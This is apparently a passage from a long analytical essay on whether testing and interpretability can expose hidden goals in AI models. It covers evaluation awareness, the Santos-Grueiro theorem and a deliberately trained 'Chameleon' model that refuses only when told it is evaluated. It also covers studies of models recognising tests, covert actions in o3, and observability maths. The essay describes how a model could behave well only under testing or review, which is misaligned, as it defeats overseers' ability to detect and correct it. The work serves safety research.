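| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 |

Twenty extra states would be enough to make the turnstile open permanently after one particular sequence of 20 coins and pushes. Programmers can easily add that many by accident. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so five such variables can turn two states into 64. They conclude that testers usually have no sensible way to justify a small limit on the number of extra states.

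Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming instead that every state of the machine is within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The number of states in such machines can grow exponentially with k. Vaandrager and Melse prove that several established methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, already catch every fault in machines that meet this assumption, which is more than the methods' inventors had claimed. The assumption seems reasonable for programmers' mistakes, which often show up a few steps away from normal use. It doesn't help with a 20-step code unless k is close to 20.

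Conformance testing is poorly suited to language models. Nobody has a specification that gives the correct answer to every prompt. The fixed length of the context window limits the number of states, but even for GPT-2 the limit is far too large to be useful. Lee and Yannakakis report that complete tests are too long to be practical even for medium-sized machines. Engineers often settle for trying every transition in the specification at least once, or for choosing inputs at random. Lee and Yannakakis warn that random inputs can take exponentially long to reach a fault behind a "narrow passage", of which a combination lock is an extreme example.

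### What a clean record shows

Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a system fails, even if they can't show that it never does. Suppose a system fails in a fraction f of the situations it meets. The chance that N independent random tests find no failures is (1 − f)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−fN) when f is small. This falls to 5% when fN is about 3. So after N tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, because if the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

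For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The actual rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't show that. Reducing the bound to one failure in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

The rule assumes that each test is drawn at random from the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose someone tests the switched tracker 10,000 times with u at 0, and users later set u to 1 in 1% of cases. The hidden target will then act ten million times in a billion uses, which is more than 30 times the upper bound given by the rule. The bound holds only for uses with u at 0.

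Testers can allow for some mismatch between the tests and actual use. If they know that no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, they can multiply the bound by ten and still rely on it. But no multiple is large enough for a situation that the tests couldn't have included. Users may also look for failures on purpose. A code word that would appear by chance once in a trillion prompts can appear every day if one person knows it.

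Testers can learn more from the same number of tests if they have some idea of what the trigger might be. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it gets a certain kind of request, and then only one time in ten, because it picks its words partly at random. Thirty tests with that kind of request would have about a 96% chance of exposing the problem, while even ten thousand tests without it would have no chance.

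### Planted triggers and ordinary training

Cryptographic work has shown that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, a malicious developer could give a model some behaviours that testing can't feasibly detect. This matters to anyone who uses a model from a developer they don't trust. Like the combination lock example, however, this work shows only that such models can exist, and doesn't show how often they would arise if nobody were trying to make one.

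Ordinary training may produce triggers that are easier to find. Training can't directly shape a goal that never affects the output, so if it taught a model to pursue a goal only in response to a trigger, that trigger must have appeared in training. Testers who draw on similar material could then come across it.

The chance that random tests include the trigger for a conditional goal depends on how many examples the model needed to learn that goal. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trains on ten million tasks and needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The trigger must then appear in at least one task in 10,000, so 30,000 random tests from the same source would have at least a 95% chance of including it. If the model could learn the goal from a single example, the trigger might appear in only one task in ten million, and the same number of tests would have a 0.3% chance of including it. So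 if models can learn conditional goals from very few examples, random testing could easily miss them.

A goal could also develop in ordinary situations and cause trouble only in a situation that training never included. A model that helps people in order to stay in service might act exactly like one whose only goal is to help, until the two goals conflict. Nobody has planted a trigger in this case, and tests that resemble the training tasks may never create the conflict, however many there are. But many different inputs would probably reveal the goal. If telling the model that its makers will replace it tomorrow brings out the difference, other messages with the same meaning should too. A tester who thinks of the conflict may therefore need only a few tests, whereas a tester who knows that a planted trigger is a six-digit code would still have a million codes to try.

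This resembles the experiments that Amin and Singh proposed for recovering a reward function. Each of their tests could rule out half of the remaining candidates, so about 20 tests could narrow a million candidates to one. On the lock, a failed test rules out one candidate in a million. Whether testing for a hidden goal is practical therefore depends on whether testers can find situations where many of the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Situations where plausible goals conflict seem promising.

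Near misses may also help testers find the trigger. Neural networks often respond similarly to similar inputs, so a prompt close to the trigger might have a weak effect, and testers could then improve the prompt step by step. Liu and colleagues' search for a prompt that separated hidden tokens worked roughly this way, but that experiment didn't involve goals. A developer who wanted only the exact trigger to work could also train the model to behave normally on every near miss.

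A narrow trigger could still arise by accident. A broad trigger can also go unnoticed in every test, for example if a model pursues a hidden goal whenever it detects no sign of testing.

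## What changes when the system can tell that it is being tested?

Testers miss a rare trigger because they are unlikely to include it in a test. Signs of testing pose a different problem because they are present in every test. If a model pursues a hidden goal only when it finds no such sign, it will pursue that goal often in ordinary use but never in a test, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the goal.

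Suppose the switched tracker has a light sensor that holds the switch u at 0 while the laboratory lights are on. Otherwise u is 1, and the tracker moves towards its hidden target. While the lights are on, the tracker will always move halfway to zero, wherever the testers push it and however many readings they take. One test with the lights off would reveal the target, but the testers would probably not think to run it unless they suspected that the lights affected the tracker.

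The tracker has evaluation awareness, which here means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. As the light sensor shows, this doesn't require the system to have beliefs about testing. Many researchers use the term for the ability to recognise tests, whether or not it affects behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still act as it would outside one, so recognising tests and behaving differently in them need separate evidence.

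### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, sets out the problem formally. An evaluation regime, E, is a finite testing procedure. It fixes a set of histories, H_E, where a history is a sequence of inputs and responses that testers could record. A hypothesis θ about the model specifies how it would behave after any history, perhaps because it follows a certain reward function. Each hypothesis gives a policy

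π_θ(a | h, z)

which is the probability that the model takes action a after history h when it has received signal z. The signal Z is anything the model can detect that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of the prompts or a safety warning at the start. It doesn't have to be reliable.

Two hypotheses are "normatively indistinguishable" if they give the same probabilities for everything the testers can record. This is the sense of "indistinguishable" used for the tracker, with the tests as the stated set of inputs.

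The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The testers see behaviour only on the finite set H_E, which leaves out some possible histories.
2. The hypotheses include some whose policies depend on Z.
3. At least two hypotheses give the same policy on H_E but different policies elsewhere.

So no test in the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. A model's compliance shows only that its policy is one of those that would have produced the same results, and some of those policies may produce misbehaviour in use.

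To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a recorded history as the product of the probabilities that the testers supply each input and that the model gives each response, then averages this product over the possible signals. Under the third assumption, every factor is the same for both hypotheses, so each record is equally likely under either one.

The proof is short because the third assumption already supplies two hypotheses that agree on every tested history. The proof doesn't use the second assumption. A turnstile that opens permanently after a 20-step code would satisfy the other two assumptions if every test were shorter than 20 steps, even though it can't detect tests. For such machines, the theorem restates Vaandrager and Melse's point that a finite set of tests proves nothing without some assumption about the possible faults.

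Evaluation awareness matters because it defeats the usual remedy of running more tests. When the difference between two hypotheses is unrelated to testing, each new test has some chance of exposing it. But if the hypotheses differ only when the sign of a test is missing, no test that carries the sign can separate them. If testers find the sign and remove it, they have moved to a new regime, and the theorem applies there only if the third assumption also holds there.

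The first assumption is true of all testing. The second seems true of any capable language model, which routinely changes its behaviour in response to instructions and other text in the prompt. The third is easy to meet if any policy, however strange, counts as a hypothesis, but then meeting it gives no information about how likely training is to produce such a policy. The reward-inference results had a similar gap, which observers could fill only with assumptions about the agent.

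Santos-Grueiro claims only that passing a test doesn't single out one policy, not that tests are useless or that a compliant model is deceiving anyone. That conclusion is sound, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how likely it is that the model has one of the bad policies that would pass the test.

### A bound on the gap

A second result in the paper limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and use. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the model is tested or used, and call the outcome R. The model receives the signal Z and takes an action A. Since R can affect the action only through the signal, the action can't contain more information about R than the signal does:

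I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin flip removes ln 2 nats of uncertainty (about 0.69), where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

Let P be the distribution of the model's actions in tests, Q the distribution in use, and M the average of the two. For a fair coin,

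I(A; R) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The quantity we want to limit is the total variation distance V between P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Since M lies midway between them, it is V/2 away from each. Pinsker's inequality says that a divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so each of the two divergences is at least V²/2, and so is their average. Putting this together gives V²/2 ≤ I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R), and therefore

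V ≤ √(2I)

where I is now short for I(Z; R), the information that the context gives about being tested.

If I is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2, so a model that leaked a secret in 1% of tests could leak it in at most 21% of uses. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no two distributions can differ by more than that. A signal that perfectly distinguishes tests from use has an I of about 0.69.

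The table applies the bound to a sign that reads either "test" or "use" and is equally reliable in both settings. The last column gives the largest gap that a model relying on the sign could produce.

| How often the sign is right | I in nats | Bound on the gap | Largest actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
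| 100% | 0.69 | None | 1.00 |

A model can misbehave much more often in use than in tests and still be caught. If it misbehaves whenever a cue that is right 60% of the time indicates that it is in use, it will misbehave in 60% of uses but also in 40% of tests, and the testers will soon notice. A model can avoid detection altogether only if its misbehaviour depends on something that occurs in use and never in tests.

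A circumstance that occurs only in real use may carry very little information about whether the system is being tested. Suppose 1% of real conversations contain something that no test does, such as access to a working bank account. Then the information I is only about 0.0035 nats, and the bound limits the gap to about 8%, although the actual gap could be at most 1%. The bound limits how often behaviour can differ, but not how much harm each difference does.

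Weak signs of a test can also add up, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) notes in a follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. A model that saw 100 independent signs, each right 60% of the time, and went with the majority would be right about 98% of the time. An agent that works for hours sees far more of its surroundings than a chatbot answering one question, so the value of *I* may be much larger for the agent.

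Testers would need an upper limit on I to use the bound as a guarantee, but measurements give only a lower limit. If some classifier can tell tests from real uses in an even mixture with 90% accuracy, I is at least 0.37. Even if the best available classifier does no better than chance, the model may be relying on a sign that the classifier misses.

### The gridworld and the Chameleon

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are there only half the time, although the lava is just as dangerous. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other tries to save steps and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 trips in each setting.

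| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent had an almost perfect test record and then failed on nearly half its trips. The presence or absence of guardrails gives about 0.22 nats of information about the setting, which allows a gap of up to 0.66. The observed gap was 0.48. Because the agents are programmed, the result shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. The concealment is also fragile, since a handful of tests without guardrails would have exposed the second agent.

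Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent, which needs the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. It fails because it is bad at navigating, not because it wants to save steps. So observers who see an agent fail in use after it has passed its tests can't conclude that it had a goal the tests didn't reveal.

The other demonstration uses a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro calls the Chameleon. It was trained to answer with the label "refuse" when told in its system prompt that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was deployed. On new user prompts, it gave the right label every time in both settings. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation prompt would have seen it always refuse.

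The result changed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning. In 2,880 trials, the model gave a valid label only a third of the time, and the correct one 15.9% of the time. It answered "comply" once in all, and "refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 trials meant to signal evaluation and 501 of the 1,440 meant to signal deployment.

Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that good behaviour under a standard evaluation prompt may not extend even to similar prompts. But the result also suggests that the Chameleon had learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of being tested. That makes it more like a model with a planted trigger than one that recognises tests it has never seen. The experiment shows that a language model can satisfy the second assumption. To find out whether ordinary training produces such models, we need to measure models that nobody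 built to satisfy it.

### How well models recognise tests

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The transcripts included ordinary chats and long sessions in which an AI agent wrote code. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the requester seemed to genuinely need the output. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

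Li and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues describe the first systematic measurement, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC among its nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

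An AUROC of 0.89 can be connected to the bound because it implies that, at some cut-off, the share of tests scoring above it exceeds the share of real conversations by at least 53 percentage points. The transcripts therefore contain enough information for a model to behave very differently in the two settings. But we can't work out from the AUROC how many real conversations score lower than every test, and those are the ones in which a model could misbehave without ever having done so during testing.

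The measurements depend heavily on the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge how realistic real coding sessions looked, using sessions from each of the six. About 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had produced the session, and every judge thought Claude Opus 4.5's sessions looked the most like real use. Unless researchers correct for this, they may be measuring whether a model recognises a writing style. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's traffic.

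Li and colleagues regard their method as giving an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This inference assumes that the model answers honestly and tries its best, which they did not check. A model with a reason to hide its ability could answer at random. To learn about its goal, researchers would then have to work out whether to believe its answers.

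### What models write about being tested

Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of the runs in some of its tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

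Tests can become unusable when a model often mentions that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model did this so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A low rate of written test awareness is harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Heidari and colleagues studied both the writing of six open-weight models and their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained a probe on each model's activations to separate benchmark prompts from prompts written by real users. At the best layer, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then had another language model check 3,000 outputs from each model on an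 honesty test for any sign that the model recognised the test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, so they tended not to pick out the same prompts.

This doesn't prove that the models silently knew about the tests. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, and a probe might detect those differences even if the model doesn't use them. But when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the "test" side, the models generally wrote more about being tested, so there was some causal connection.

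Recent system cards describe a similar mismatch in larger models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often recognise them without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared largely able to separate tests from real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 also describes significant awareness of testing that the model didn't always put into words.

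Different tests can show changes in opposite directions. Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors on one measure, but less often in results from Petri, an automated testing tool. Anthropic trusted the first measure.

The same difficulty affects GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has another model read Astra's written reasoning to measure how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an online critique, objects that Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might recognise tests more often and mention them less. The critique also speculates that Astra may be deciding not to mention them, but the objection doesn't depend on this, since a model that writes less overall will tend to write less about tests.

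### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of written rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or doing badly on purpose, fell from 13% to 0.4% after this training, across 26 kinds of test unlike those it was trained on.

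But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, and that unawareness made them more frequent. They couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

Suppose the trained model recognised 80% of the tests and took covert actions in none of those, but in 2% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.4%, the figure in the study. If it never mistook real use for a test, its rate there could be 2%, five times as high. These proportions are invented, and the real ones might be much less worrying, but we can't work them out from the overall rate.

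A model can develop this kind of awareness without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding that o3 came to reason about grading and monitoring through training aimed purely at capabilities. Because nobody set out to produce this reasoning, it supports Santos-Grueiro's second assumption better than the Chameleon does, though it doesn't show that o3 had a stable hidden goal.

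The size of the effect varies. Anthropic says that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, but considers the trend worth watching closely. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in open models, how well a model detects a test, how much its behaviour changes and how easily that change can be controlled can diverge substantially. An AUROC of 0.89 for detecting tests therefore doesn't measure how misleading a model's test results are.

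Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that recognises a simulation might attack a target in it because no real person would be harmed, or cheat because it takes the task for a puzzle. Li and colleagues list both bad behaviour that has no consequences and deliberate underperformance among the ways awareness can distort a result. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

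In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings. OpenAI advised readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Making tests look like use

The most direct way to check for evaluation awareness is to run the same task with and without a suspected sign of testing, for example by turning off the laboratory lights. A change in behaviour shows that the sign matters, but unchanged behaviour rules out only that sign.

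Another approach is to start from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who take a recorded conversation, remove the last reply and have a new model write its own. If the conversation is a single message from a real user, the new model receives the same input it would have received in use. I is then close to zero, so the bound guarantees that the model's reply will be close to what it would have written for that user.

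Longer conversations are harder to reproduce because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine of the last messages, but the original model's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested. Agents are also hard to test because testers have to simulate the websites, files and colleagues that respond to what the agent does, and any mistake in the simulation could reveal that it is a test.

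OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulated deployment can be significantly better than traditional tests at discovering new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how often they will occur. It adds that traditional tests remain crucial for situations that are very unlikely to arise in normal use.

Those rare situations include conflicts between plausible goals, which seemed the most promising tests for a hidden goal. Replayed ordinary conversations seldom contain such a conflict, so testers have to invent one, and a model might recognise that an invented crisis with a convenient opportunity to misbehave is a test. More informative tests therefore tend to be less realistic, at least for goals that show only under unusual conditions.

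Developers could instead try to make the model less sensitive to signs of testing. In the follow-up paper, Santos-Grueiro applies the bound to the information that reaches the internal representations a model uses to make decisions, and trains models so that these representations carry less of it. The experiments covered three planted problems in two open-weight models: flattering certain users, writing insecure code in response to a trigger, and leaking private data. The training reduced all three without measurable loss of usefulness.

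In some cases, though, the bad behaviour faded while a probe could still tell the settings apart. In others, it returned as the researchers applied more pressure. Even when a probe fails, that shows only that this type of probe can't find the information. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make it harder for a model to behave differently in tests, but can't guarantee that it won't.

### Watching real use

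Observers who record what a model does in real use don't have to infer it from tests. The model may still behave differently when it detects monitoring, but the observers can avoid giving it any sign. Suppose a company waits until conversations are over and then picks 1% of them at random for review. Nothing in a conversation can reveal whether the company will pick it, so I is zero for the question "will someone review this?", and the reviewed conversations are a fair sample of the rest. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in 10,000, the reviewed 1% of a billion conversations would include about 1,000 examples.

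The reviewers still have to recognise the misbehaviour. A subtle error in code may look like an ordinary mistake, and a model that knows reviews are possible could restrict itself to misbehaviour of that kind. Like feedback control, review works only after the model has acted. The reviewers could check risky actions before allowing them, but this adds delay, and the model may be able to detect the check.

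A model that behaved well in every conversation because anyone might review it later would be safe for as long as the reviews continued. Its record would still be consistent with a goal that it would pursue if they stopped. Uncertainty about whether it is being tested could have a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment with six judges, real coding sessions received an average score of about 0.5, so about half of the answers mistook them for tests. A model that made this mistake as often while working, and behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would also behave well in much of its real use. Developers can't count on such mistakes continuing, because the newest models in each commercial family were the best at telling tests from real use.

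## Do interpretability tools make more of the system observable?

Interpretability tools do make more of the system observable in the formal sense. A tool that reads a model's internals is a new sensor, and it can reveal parts of the state that never affect the output. This is attractive because a model can behave well in every test and reviewed conversation without showing why. But the formal result assumes that the readings are perfect and that the observer knows which internal quantity to look for, and neither assumption holds for a large neural network.

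### A new row in C

For the tracker with the disconnected target g, A is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], C is [1, 0] and the rank is 1.

Now suppose someone opens the case and attaches a second sensor to the tracker's memory. It reads εg, where ε is some fixed number that the observer knows. This adds a row to C, which becomes [[1, 0], [0, ε]]. The observability matrix then has four rows:

[[1, 0], [0, ε], [0.5, 0], [0, ε]]

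Its rank is 2 for any nonzero ε, so the target is now observable. The tracker still moves exactly as before, but an observer can now distinguish a tracker that stores 8 from one that stores −8 before anyone reconnects the target. The observer could not do this by watching or pushing the tracker.

Adding a sensor can't lower the rank, but it doesn't always raise it. A second sensor that read twice the position would add the row [2, 0], and the rank would stay at 1. So when researchers train a probe on a model's activations, they need to check whether it reads anything that the output didn't already show.

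### How well a sensor reads the target

The rank test gives the same result for ε = 0.1 and ε = 1,000, but when readings are noisy, the target g is much harder to estimate with the smaller ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. To estimate g, the observer divides the reading by 0.1, which also multiplies the noise by ten, so an estimate from one reading has a standard deviation of 10. An observer who used that estimate to choose between g = 8 and g = −8 would be wrong about 21% of the time.

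Averaging N independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 1/(ε√N). A hundred readings bring it down from 10 to 1, so the observer would almost never confuse 8 with −8. If ε were 0.001, the same precision would take a million readings.

Engineers measure how well they can read a state with the observability Gramian. For a system that moves in steps, it is

W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + (CA²)ᵀ(CA²) + …

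with one term for each time at which the observer takes readings. The superscript T means that the rows and columns change places. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the inverse of W gives the errors of the best estimate: its diagonal entries are the variances (squared standard deviations) for each state variable. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) derives this for systems that change continuously. In statistics, W is the Fisher information about the starting state, as *Duality of Stochastic Observability and Constructability and Links to Fisher Information* (2024) explains, and a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance.

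For the original tracker, which moves halfway to its target at each step, two readings of its position give

W = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

and the inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 5]]. The variance of the target is 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.2. This agrees with the earlier formula for the target, twice the second reading minus the first, because doubling a reading multiplies its variance by four, and the other reading adds one more.

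The table compares several trackers, all with the same unit noise.

| Tracker | Rank | Standard deviation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, k = 0.5, two position readings | 2 | 2.2 |
| Connected, k = 0.01, two position readings | 2 | 141 |
| Disconnected, no memory sensor | 1 | No limit |
| Disconnected, memory sensor with ε = 0.1, one reading | 2 | 10 |
| Disconnected, memory sensor with ε = 0.1, 100 readings | 2 | 1 |

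The tracker with k = 0.01 passes the rank test, but after two readings its observer knows much less about the target than an observer who has a weak sensor on the memory of a disconnected tracker.

The uncertainty also depends on which combination of state variables the observer wants to estimate. In the table's first tracker, the point halfway between the starting position and the target has a standard deviation of only 1, because the second reading measures that point directly.

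These calculations can make a system look more observable than it is. When W has no inverse, Cellini and colleagues add a small number λ to its diagonal to make it invertible, and they warn that too large a λ creates artificial observability. For the disconnected tracker with no memory sensor, λ = 0.01 would give the target a standard deviation of 10, the same as one reading from the real sensor, although the observer has learned nothing about the target.

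### What counts as noise in a neural network

Running the same text through a neural network twice produces almost exactly the same activations. For someone trying to read a goal from those activations, the noise is everything else that changes them from one input to the next, such as the text's subject or length. Rereading the same input therefore adds nothing, so the hundred readings have to come from different inputs and have independent errors.

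The errors in the readings may not be independent. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 10, and a tenth of the variance comes from an error that all the readings share, for example because a probe's training data made it read too high. The average of a hundred readings then has a standard deviation of about 3.3, instead of the 1 it would have if the errors were independent, and no number of readings will bring it below about 3.2.

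An observer can at least collect readings of a constant goal over a long period. A goal in the weights doesn't drift while the model is in use, so old readings remain relevant until developers train the model again. If the goal drifted at random, an observer could infer little about its present value from readings taken long ago.

### An auditor needs only one function of the state

An auditor investigating a model's goals wants one quantity that depends on the model's weights, and doesn't need to recover the billions of weights themselves. Kalman's original definition allowed an observer to recover one weighted sum of the state variables without recovering the others. The modern term for this is functional observability.

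Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, define it for a quantity z = Fx, where x is the state and F lists the weight that each state variable gets in the sum. A linear system is functionally observable if, whatever its starting state, knowing the inputs and outputs over some finite time is enough to determine the starting value of z. They prove that this holds exactly when

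rank [O; F] = rank O

where O is the observability matrix and [O; F] is the same matrix with F added underneath. In other words, F must add nothing to the rank.

The condition works because every reading is a row of O times the starting state. If F is a weighted sum of those rows, the observer can calculate z as the same weighted sum of the readings. For the connected tracker with k = 0.5, the target's row is [0, 1], which equals 2 × [0.5, 0.5] − [1, 0]. This is the combination already used to find the target. If F isn't a weighted sum of the rows, some pair of starting states produces the same readings but different values of z.

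Perrier's toy model has two weights and a score that is their sum, so every row of the observability matrix is [1, 1]. An auditor can recover the sum, because adding its row, F = [1, 1], to the matrix leaves the rank unchanged, but can't recover the first weight, because adding F = [1, 0] raises the rank.

*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example, with ten state variables and sensors on two of them. One variable affects neither sensor, even indirectly, so the rank is 9 and the system isn't fully observable. But the target variable, the one to be estimated, does affect the sensors and can be recovered. In a version of the network that is fully observable, a standard estimator has to reconstruct all eight unmeasured variables, while one designed for the target variable reconstructs only two.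 If one of the two sensors is removed, the target variable can still be recovered, but the estimator designed for it has to reconstruct seven variables.

The same paper applies the method to epidemics, estimating infection rates in areas with little testing from data collected elsewhere. This is encouraging for auditors because it shows that one important quantity in a system can be easy to estimate even when the system is far too large to reconstruct. But epidemiologists have the advantage of knowing that the quantity they want is the number of infected people. The theory takes F as given, and so does *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger* (2026), a paper on how small such estimators can be.

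### Full access leaves the function to be found

A developer who has a model's weights and can record its activations has something close to a sensor on every state variable. C is then the identity matrix, and the rank is as high as it can be. Every possible F passes the test, including the one that gives the goal, if there is one, and one that adds up 50 weights picked at random, so the test can't help the developer choose between them.

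A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, are becoming easier to record. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a tool that copies them while the model is serving users. The tool slowed the model by 0.4% to 6.8% when processing requests in batches, and by about 6% on average in live use under moderate load. In a test on a small model, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical for most recording locations. It changed very slightly for a few, because the extra step interfered with how the software combines calculations. The tool also couldn't record attention patterns (how strongly the model relates each token to the others), since fast software never stores them in full. A developer can usually get around these minor limits by running a slower copy of the model later.

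Interpreting the numbers is much harder. Suppose a tracker's memory holds 1,000 unlabelled numbers, one of which is its target. Reading them all doesn't show which one that is. An observer can find it by changing each number in turn and checking whether the tracker moves differently, which takes at most 1,000 trials. The same test would identify both numbers if the target were the sum of two of them, even though there are 499,500 possible pairs. But if the target affects the tracker's movement only while a switch is on, changing the numbers will have no effect until the observer also finds the switch.

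A network's goal could depend on many of its weights in a complicated way. Researchers usually train a probe instead of searching through functions by hand. They collect examples for which they already know the answers, and the probe learns to predict those answers from a pattern in the network's activations. This works well for a property like the language of a text, but for goals it requires models whose goals somebody already knows.

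### Inputs nobody tried

Activations also show only what a model does with the input it was given. The switched tracker moves according to 0.5x + 0.5ug, where u is the switch and g is the target. A sensor on the product ug would read zero for every target while u is 0, so the rank would stay at 1 however many readings an observer took with the switch off. A sensor on the memory would read the target immediately, whether the switch was on or off.

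Something similar can happen in a network. Many designs include units that output zero unless their input passes a threshold. If a unit that contributes to some behaviour stays at zero during every test, the testers can't learn from its activations what it does when it switches on. The weights contain this information, since they determine the model's response to every possible input. Someone who took apart a combination lock might be able to read its code from the mechanism instead of trying a million codes. This seems to me the best argument for studying weights, although nobody can yet read a large network that easily.

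A probe can also fail on new inputs even when the property it detects is still present. For example, if dishonesty and a formal tone always occurred together in its training data, the probe might rely on the tone and miss dishonesty in casual language. So anyone who claims that a probe can detect a property should specify the inputs for which this is true, as should anyone who claims that two goals are indistinguishable.

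### Probes in robot-control models

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) include this requirement in their definition of an observable feature. They study models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A "feature" is any measurable attribute of the model's output or the robot's behaviour, such as the position of the robot's hand or which object it picks up. A feature is observable at a given layer if a single function of that layer's activations gives the feature's correct value for every input in a stated collection. An observer therefore can't fit a new function to each input.

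No real probe meets this definition perfectly, so the researchers measured how close probes come. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, on four robot-control models and tested them on the tenth of the data they had held back from training. The score, R², is the share of the variation in a feature that the probe accounts for. It ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand and from 0.53 to 0.99 for the hand's orientation.

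Probes for the model's next movements did worse, especially on data from real robots, where scores were about a third lower than in simulation. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that models trained on varied human demonstrations may represent actions in a more complex way, and that real movements are noisier and so harder to predict.

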